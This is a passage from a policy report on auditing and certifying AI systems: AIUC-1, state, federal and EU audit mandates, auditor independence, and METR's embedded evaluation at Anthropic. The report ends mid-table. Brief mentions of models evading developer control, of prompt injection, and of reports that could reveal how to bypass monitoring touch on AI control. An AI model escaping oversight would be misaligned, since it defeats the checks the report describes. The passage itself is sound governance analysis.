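AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. In February 2026, it arranged a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. The policy covers financial losses from data leaks and invented facts, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast with an AIUC co-founder, describes a link to the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

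Zeltser worries about this arrangement because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that inflated ratings for companies that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if a certified agent caused an insured loss.

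The strength of this reason depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring a weak agent that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected claim is $100,000, so AIUC would lose money on average if it paid the whole claim. If other insurers paid 80%, AIUC's expected share would be $20,000, and it would make $30,000 on average. Those insurers would probably charge more or leave if claims mounted, but that could take years.

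Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to worry about harms that nobody claims for, such as an unfair rejection that the applicant never finds out about.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and its quarterly tests. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The combination makes sense because accountants are good at checking whether staff followed a procedure all year, while AIUC tries to make the agent fail.

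Everyone involved also stands to gain. The AICPA's members get new work, and AIUC gets an established profession's endorsement of a standard that is about a year old. The New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA, 2025) described an earlier AICPA report that urged accountants to help develop the criteria for AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the firm that became AIUC-1's first auditor, praised the offering as a promising step. But she warns that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent.

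### Other schemes

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, runs STAR, a public registry where technology providers list their security assessments. It has extended STAR to AI, using its own list of requirements, the AI Controls Matrix. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to check, among other things, how a company assesses its suppliers and whether audit findings lead to plans with deadlines. These questions are mostly about how the company works, so a company could answer them well even if its AI agent could be tricked into issuing a refund.

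Since June 2026, companies with an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to add its mark to their STAR listing, as the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced. Buyers can then find the certificate and the STAR listing in one place, but they still have to know that the two cover different things.

### Crosswalks and what they hide

A vendor with customers in several industries may face three or four of these schemes at once. It can save work with a *crosswalk*, a table that matches one scheme's requirements to another's. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* is meant to help companies certified under AIUC-1 meet the AI Controls Matrix.

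Even official crosswalks contain loose matches. NIST, the American standards agency, recommends in its voluntary AI risk framework that organisations retire AI systems safely. The agency's crosswalk matches this recommendation to the part of ISO/IEC 42001 on "AI system operation and monitoring". A company could monitor its screening tool carefully and still have no plan for the applicants' data after switching the tool off.

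Estimates of how much two schemes overlap also vary widely. Braidwood, in *ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act*, estimates that ISO/IEC 42001 covers about 70–80% of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Art of Service finds that the standard provides evidence for 17 of 43 requirements, or 40%. Both sell compliance products, and neither percentage accounts for some requirements taking far more work than others. The Art of Service also explains that every ISO/IEC 42001 control has at least one possible match in its database before review, so a crosswalk that counted possible matches would show far more overlap than one that counted only matches a reviewer had accepted.

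### Human oversight under two schemes

Suppose the résumé-screening company launches an agent that emails rejections to applicants, and a recruiter can stop it. The company wants an AIUC-1 certificate and one from HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security and has drafted requirements for AI. Both schemes have a requirement about human intervention, so a crosswalk would probably match the two requirements.

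| Evidence | Use under AIUC-1 | Use under HITRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration that the recruiter can stop the agent | Shows that users can intervene | Shows that the control exists |
| Written rule on which rejections need review | Helps define high-risk outputs | Counts as a policy |
| Check that recruiters with disabilities can use the stop button | Part of the intervention requirement | Probably little use |
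| The company's own reviews of how well the control works | Not part of the core requirement | Raises the score for measurement |
| Records of how it dealt with problems | Useful background | Raises the score for management |

The company can reuse the first two items almost unchanged. The other three differ because an AIUC-1 audit checks whether people can intervene, while HITRUST's assessors also score how well the company measures and manages the control. They can give some credit even for an unwritten policy.

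The schemes also differ in how much they leave optional. AIUC lists its requirements on intervention and on flagging risky outputs for review as optional, and treats human approval of sensitive actions as a supplementary control. A buyer therefore can't assume from an AIUC-1 certificate that a person approves the rejections.

None of this evidence shows that the recruiter catches mistakes. If she reviews 2,000 rejections and overrules four, the agent may be making few mistakes, or she may be clicking "approve" without reading. An auditor could test this by adding 50 clearly wrong rejections to the ones she reviews. If she catches only ten, the company has very little oversight, even though it has a stop button and a log.

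The Art of Service matches the AI Act's article on human oversight to a SOC 2 criterion about choosing controls that reduce risk. An accountant could decide that this criterion is met by looking at controls on passwords and software changes, without asking whether anyone can overrule the AI.

### Does competition raise quality?

Competition can fill gaps in older schemes. AIUC-1 covered prompt injection and tool misuse more than a year before the AICPA proposed adding AI risks to SOC 2. The AICPA might have proposed this anyway, since its members' clients were already using AI agents, but a rival scheme gave it another reason to do so.

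However, vendors choose the scheme, the auditor and much of the scope. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a vendor can put forward its safest product. He also writes that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says that a company with AI governance in place may get certified in five to ten weeks. That may be enough time for a well-prepared company, but buyers can't tell from the certificate whether a quick audit was thorough.

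Whether competition helps therefore depends mainly on what buyers reward. If a bank's purchasing department only checks that a vendor has some certificate, the vendor has good reason to pick the cheapest and most lenient one. If the bank reads the exceptions and asks for failure rates, a stricter scheme can win customers. Large buyers can afford to do this, but a shop with 20 employees probably can't, and rejected job applicants have no say in which certificate the employer accepts.

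AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring AI developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then risk their own money on their judgement of a developer, so someone other than the buyer would have a reason to care about rigour. AIUC's business is a voluntary version of this idea, though AIUC also earns money from the certificates.

Imposing a single scheme would stop vendors from shopping around, but it would expose every buyer to the same blind spots. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". If every scheme instead had to run the same core tests and publish its failure rates, schemes could still compete on how much they check beyond that minimum. Someone could also submit the same deliberately flawed agent to each scheme and publish which ones certified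 it.

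## Laws and pledges that require audits and decide who may audit

A company that finds every private scheme too strict can go without a certificate unless a customer or a law requires one. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. That same year, California passed two laws about the auditors, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms since 2023.

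| | Illinois | California | Federal draft bill | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | AI developers with a very large model and revenue above $500 million | Nobody, under these two laws | Large frontier developers | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Criteria | One section of the act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | The bill's requirements, and whether the developer's framework is adequate | The act's duties, and any codes of conduct the platform has joined |
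| Auditor | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Anyone on the state register, from 2029 | A federally licensed organisation | An independent organisation with proven expertise |
| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | Not set | Twice a year | At least yearly |
| Who sees the report | State officials and the public, with redactions | The audited company | A federal centre, which publishes overall findings | Regulators, and the public with redactions |
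| Possible consequence | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The auditor can lose its registration | Referral for enforcement | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

### What auditors check in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, which will probably both need audits, supported the bill.

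The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A developer that used as much computation but had combined revenue of $400 million is exempt.

Each of these developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how the developer identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An auditor under this act would have no reason to examine whether a chatbot makes teenagers dependent on it.

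The act limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", although Cooley, a law firm, describes it as covering compliance with the whole act. That section requires the developer to follow its framework, publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor would therefore check how the framework deals with incidents, but might not check whether the company reported a given incident on time.

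The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, security and internal use, but the developer chooses its own thresholds. A developer could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework. The auditor may recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but the act does not require the auditor to give an opinion on whether the framework is strict enough.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The act defines neither term. If a developer published nine of ten model reports on time and the tenth three weeks late, most auditors would probably find substantial compliance. They might disagree if the late report concerned the developer's most dangerous model.

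The first auditors may also have little to examine. Developers' duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor who started that month could check the framework's design, as in a Type 1 SOC report, but would have hardly any record of how it worked in Illinois, which a Type 2 report would require. Many developers will have older records because California already requires similar frameworks, but the Illinois act does not specify what period the first audit must cover.

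### Which auditing standards could apply

The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They were not written to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The legislature did not name a standard, so auditors will have to decide how to apply the phrase.

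| Candidate | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants' standards for financial statements | The closest match to the act's wording | Rules about anything except accounts |
| AICPA attestation standards, or ISAE 3000 | A method for testing and reporting on non-financial claims | Technical tests for AI |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | A method for auditing how an organisation manages AI | Methods for testing frontier models |
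| AI Assurance Levels | Access and methods designed for frontier developers | General acceptance, since they date from January 2026 |

The attestation standards seem the best fit for conducting the audit, and California's new law on auditors refers to them by name. An auditor could use them to plan the work, keep records and support a conclusion, but would still need specialists to judge the safety tests.

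Suppose a developer promises in its framework that fewer than 1% of requests for help with a cyberattack will succeed, and its records show no successes in 200 independent attempts. By the 3/n rule, that result rules out only success rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The developer would need about 300 attempts without a success to support its claim. An accountant who checked only that the attempts took place and that staff recorded them correctly could approve a claim that the evidence does not support.

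The act requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier safety. An accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring specialists for the job. A research group such as METR already has specialists but would have to show it can follow professional auditing standards. Joint teams of accountants and researchers seem likely, at least at first.

The act also does not specify the level of assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both report substantial compliance. Each report must describe the methods and the information reviewed, so an expert reader may be able to tell how much work each auditor did, unless the developer has redacted the relevant passages.

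### Access, redactions and fines

The developer must give auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read the material on its premises. The act does not expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or run their own tests on a model. Auditors could argue that a model is among the necessary materials, but a developer could also argue that documents are enough.

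The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected them to obtain some unredacted reports. But the audit provisions give them no clear right to demand one. If a developer redacted the only serious finding as a trade secret, the attorney general might have to start an investigation to find out what it was.

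A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework. The attorney general has to bring a case before a developer can be fined, even after an unfavourable report, and nobody else can sue under the act.

These fines are small for the companies concerned. At the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost roughly the same amount, so a developer that skipped its first audit and paid the maximum fine might not lose any money. Bad publicity and the higher fine for a second violation would probably matter more.

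Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Audits are partly meant for these uses, but the risk gives companies a reason to involve lawyers in what the auditor sees and how the report describes it. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. A trial could help developers fix real problems, and the public would then read about fewer of them in the first official report.

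### California's register of auditors

California's legislature has repeatedly considered requiring companies to get audits. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an early version of the state's frontier AI law required a yearly audit, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the law. They also dropped audits from a law on companion chatbots. The committee found no California law that required an independent audit of an AI system, and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how.

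Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 meant to supply some of those rules. One, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of how well a chatbot writes poetry would not count.

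To register, an auditor must list the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, and the standards it uses. It must also explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. But it doesn't have to pass an examination or show a minimum level of experience, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. A buyer could use the register to see what an auditor claims about itself, and an employee or client could use it to report misconduct.

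The law's rules on conduct are more demanding than its entry requirements:

- Auditors may not have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although they may accept reasonable pay for the audit.
- They may not evaluate a system or control that they materially designed or operated for the client.
- People working on an audit may not look for a job with the client during the audit.
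- Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the past 12 months may not work on it.

An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final text lets them start negotiating for one as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for such a job may go easy on the client without telling anyone.

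Auditors must give the client a report that covers the results, any deficiencies and the limits of the audit, including material gaps in access. The law does not require the auditor or the client to publish it. Under this law, applicants rejected by a hiring tool would therefore learn only what the company chose to tell them, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 requires a public summary.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Other auditors answer to the Government Operations Agency, which can remove them from the register after giving them a chance to fix the problem. This arrangement avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, but it also means two auditors who made the same mistake could face different investigators and penalties.

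### Independent verification organisations

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status, *independent verification organisation* (IVO), for auditors with expertise in AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a system's risks, has suitable experts and is free from the client's control. A client may pay an IVO at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result.

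This law doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or have an audit. IVOs report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding. They don't have to disclose what they found at any particular company, so the law will produce more information about auditors than about AI systems.

The July version of the bill would have created a state commission to write two levels of safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Lawmakers removed the commission and both sets of standards on 24 August. They kept working groups to help identify existing standards. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

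In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the result "first-in-the-nation". Other states have considered similar ideas, including Virginia (HB 797), Ohio (HB 628) and Connecticut (a pilot programme).

A company's main incentive to use the scheme may be the audit's value as evidence in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's use of a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A hospital sued over a diagnostic tool could cite such an audit as evidence that it had taken care. The patient could reply that the auditor had tested an older version or had not looked at patients like her.

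### The opponents' case

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Workday and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine. It made the same objection to AB 1405 in *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California*.

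Its strongest objection is about competence. SB 813 requires the agency to consider an applicant's expertise, but it sets no minimum experience and does not require accreditation or independent checks of the applicant's methods. The state's label could therefore make a weak auditor look trustworthy to buyers and courts. The agency can still write strict criteria, so this risk depends on what it publishes by 2028.

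The association also points out that the law does not explain who formally "identifies" a standard. This problem probably became worse when lawmakers removed the commission that would have published the standards. If the agency mentions five standards in its working papers, a defendant might claim credit for an audit against any of them. Although the law keeps audits voluntary, companies may feel they need one in case someone sues them. The association wanted lawmakers to state that not hiring an IVO could not by itself prove negligence. The enacted text rules out liability based solely on a failure to follow a standard, which covers only part of that request.

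The argument that the law is premature is weaker. TechNet, another trade group, had joined a letter against AB 1405 that called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards for procedures and conduct. If auditors must exist before lawmakers can require audits, someone has to develop them, and rules that take effect in 2028 and 2029 leave time to do so. TechNet argues that international bodies should do this work because companies could otherwise face incompatible rules in each state. That concern is reasonable for a developer that sells one model everywhere, but international standards for auditing frontier models do not yet exist.

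The Business Software Alliance would prefer that companies run risk management programmes and impact assessments. Like internal audits, these can catch problems early. But the company usually writes them itself, so outsiders have much less reason to believe the results.

### Federal pledges and proposals

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and on 3 December the White House published dates for carrying them out. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

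The companies will thus have to choose auditors a month before the deadline for those standards. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract, since the White House has set no date for finishing the audits. Critics also say the accord does not define a qualified auditor. One company might hire a team that has tested frontier models for years while another hires an accounting firm that has never examined one, yet both could say they had kept their word.

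The pledge covers Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and takes effect a year before the Illinois audits begin. It may be most useful as practice for those audits, if the companies and auditors publish enough for others to learn from. But the pledge is voluntary, so a company that backs out would not be fined.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June, would define auditors much more closely. A federal centre would license IVOs and set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules. Large frontier developers would hire an IVO twice a year and give it timely access to staff and unredacted records. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, which the Illinois act does not require. The centre could discipline an IVO or revoke its licence, and could refer a developer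 to the attorney general. The draft is one of several federal proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by early December.

Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois General Assembly allowed developers to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state's emergency management agency finds it equivalent. Among other conditions, the document must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A law based on the June draft might qualify, but the White House accord probably would not, because it is voluntary.

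### The EU's Digital Services Act

Audits under the Digital Services Act cover the algorithms that decide what people see on services such as YouTube and TikTok, though the act is not specific to AI. It is the longest-running legal mandate for auditing algorithmic systems on this scale. Platforms must assess *systemic risks*, such as harm to children or elections, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Auditors then check whether the platform has met these and the act's other duties.

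The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two standard levels. Auditors have a right to access data and premises and to question the company, a firmer legal right of access than the Illinois act gives. For any result other than "positive", they must recommend specific measures. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out, or why it won't.

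Large accounting firms wrote many of the first audit reports, which came out in late 2024. These firms know how to test whether a company followed a procedure, such as answering users' complaints on time. Systemic risk is much harder to audit. Suppose a video platform finds that it recommends a stream of dieting videos to some teenagers, and responds by limiting them to one in ten videos. One auditor might consider this effective because exposure has fallen, while another might want evidence that fewer teenagers come to harm. The act doesn't set a figure for judging effectiveness, so two auditors can both provide reasonable assurance and still disagree.

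The EU has stronger enforcement powers. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the act, or up to $30 million for a company with revenue of $500 million. In Illinois, the same company would pay at most $1 million for a first violation.

The EU's rules on who may audit are also more detailed. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform chooses its auditor, subject to these rules, and pays for the audit.

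## Whether auditors are independent

The company under audit usually chooses and pays its AI auditor, as it does under the Digital Services Act. An auditor can also lose independence through consulting work, hopes of a job with the company, limits on what it may examine or publish, or friendship.

### How auditors lose independence

Suppose an auditor charges a vendor of hiring software $40,000 a year and expects to keep the client for five years. A harsh report after the first audit could cost the auditor the remaining $160,000, while a lenient one costs it nothing unless someone finds out. The auditor can protect that income without lying, by accepting a doubtful explanation or calling a serious fault minor.

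A firm that advises a client and then audits it has to judge its own work. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the safety controls it later reviews. ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certifiers from doing this, but Desai points out that the White House accord neither defines independence nor explains how to handle conflicts of interest.

Other business ties can have a similar effect. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, is also a business partner that helps other companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is far too large to depend on this work, but the people who run the partnership would not want a damaging report.

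Auditors may also hope to work for the company they audit. AI developers pay very well. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes of METR cites their "skyrocketing" pay as one reason her nonprofit needs more money to recruit researchers. An evaluator who could double their salary by moving to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even without a job offer.

A company's control over an audit's scope and publication is a separate threat because it can make an honest auditor's work misleading. The company can ask a narrow question whose answer it already knows, or commission a broad audit and publish only the favorable parts. Social closeness between auditors and the people they audit is the hardest threat to regulate because personal relationships don't appear in contracts.

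### Two disputed hiring audits

HireVue, an American company that sells video interviews and automated assessments, hired ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consulting firm, to audit part of its software. In January 2021, HireVue presented the result as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler of Brookings read the audit and disagreed. He wrote in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that ORCAA had examined one use of the software, but not the facial analysis or the predictions of job performance that critics had attacked.

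HireVue had a fair reason to leave facial analysis out of the audit, since it was dropping the feature. But HireVue offered the report only to anyone who accepted restrictions on its use, so most people who saw the announcement could not check it against the report. HireVue controlled what the audit covered, the announcement and access to the report, which was enough to leave readers with too favourable an impression. The dispute doesn't show that ORCAA was biased.

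Pymetrics, which assessed job applicants with computer games, was more open and gave researchers at Northeastern University access to its source code and data. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported that the software correctly carried out the company's promised check against the four-fifths rule. However, as the paper disclosed, pymetrics funded the audit, several of its employees were co-authors, and the audit did not cover whether the games identified good workers.

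### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

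The new rules made several changes at once:

- Plants could no longer choose their auditor, because the researchers assigned auditors at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called *back-checking*.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

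Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where an auditor would put an invented number so that the plant passed without looking too clean.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was breaking the pollution limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

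The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all of them together. Random assignment might have little effect without back-checks, since a lazy auditor could still invent readings, and back-checks might produce most of the effect even if plants still chose their auditors.

The result applies well to audits that produce a number someone else can reproduce. New York City could assign bias auditors at random, pay them from a fund and have a second team recalculate a sample of impact ratios from the same data. The recalculation would catch an auditor who changed the figures, but it would not reveal that the vendor had supplied a flattering dataset.

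The Gujarat example carries over less well to frontier AI. An engineer could check an audit there by taking another reading at the same chimney a few weeks later, and a legal limit determined whether the result was acceptable. Two competent teams assessing whether a model could escape its developer's control may honestly reach different conclusions. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random, whereas only a few organisations have experience inside frontier AI companies. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a polluting plant, which gave the plant reason to fear an accurate report, but most AI regulators have weaker powers.

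### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic pays METR no audit fee under their arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators workspace and equipment. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

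METR publishes its own assessments and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted material, as Сизов reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

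Assessors have less freedom in OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of two or three months might matter more than it would in a financial audit, because an AI developer could release another model in that time.

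Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and AI auditor, thinks that embedding evaluators puts their impartiality at risk. He told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk go to staff drinks on Friday nights and enjoy it, until the people they should criticise are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

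Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison gives some support to Chiodo and Edwards. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described examiners who deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed had seen examiners captured within three weeks. Those examiners had legal powers that METR lacks.

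Keeping evaluators outside the building also limits what they can learn. Chiodo himself says that auditors mainly need access to people, and an evaluator who meets engineers twice a year will learn less than one who sees them every day. A sensible compromise would be for an embedded team to gather the evidence and for colleagues who have never worked at the company to write the conclusion.

### Who decides what to redact

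Chiodo and Edwards also object to redactions. Chiodo told Krywko that if a company's first proposal reserves the right to hold material back, "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards is still wary and expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

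Chiodo's objection is too sweeping, because some secrets deserve protection. A report that explained exactly how to get past a company's monitoring would help attackers. But Edwards is right that commercial interests will affect borderline cases. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it announced the METR arrangement, and it needed to persuade investors that safety problems would not get in the way.

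METR's November assessment of research speed shows how much the exact terms matter. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from that post, which is much broader than the categories it had announced in October. This let Anthropic withhold most of the key evidence, although METR published a table of the important items that METR could and could not discuss.

METR still published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators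 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An evaluator that had lost all its independence would probably not have published this, or the finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. These examples don't rule out a milder form of capture, in which evaluators publish their criticisms but soften them, because outsiders can't see what an unsoftened version would have contained.

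### METR's ties to the companies it assesses

METR has a better claim to financial independence than an auditor that depends on fees. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it no longer takes donations from employees of frontier developers, which it once allowed within limits. Its supporters include charitable foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. In August, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. METR could still pay its staff if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

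METR would, however, lose the access that makes its reports valuable. AI companies also give METR large amounts of free *tokens*, the units in which they sell use of their models. When METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. It spent them on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

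In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that it is not. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify an accountant. The post also describes indirect financial links to Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

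These links don't show that anyone influenced a METR report, and Gyges admits having no proof that Coefficient meant the RAND money for METR. The social ties are a stronger objection because METR itself reports them. The objection about free tokens falls between these two in strength. An evaluator needs to use a company's models to test them, so free access for testing is hardly a gift. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which saves it money.

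Gyges's other objections concern power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel its government examiner. METR has been modest about its role in the past. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, written before companies and politicians began to describe embedded evaluators as a check on the industry, states that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

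Legal definitions of independence may still allow social ties between auditors and developers. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of California's SB 813, Anthropic has proposed that the law require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts involving the individuals who carry out the review. An organisation could meet the second requirement by assigning staff who know nobody at the company, even if their manager's closest friends worked there.

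### When auditor and auditee share the same AI

Auditors increasingly use AI systems to read logs and check other AI systems. If the auditor's AI has the same blind spot as the company's AI, it will miss the same faults, a problem that rules on financial and personal ties don't cover. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects and take the lowest as the overall grade.

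| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components in common | Whether someone could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family, tools, safeguards and hosting | The audited AI could, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The AI could not, but its operator or provider could |
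| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody could change a record unnoticed once it exists, but the provider could invent one beforehand |
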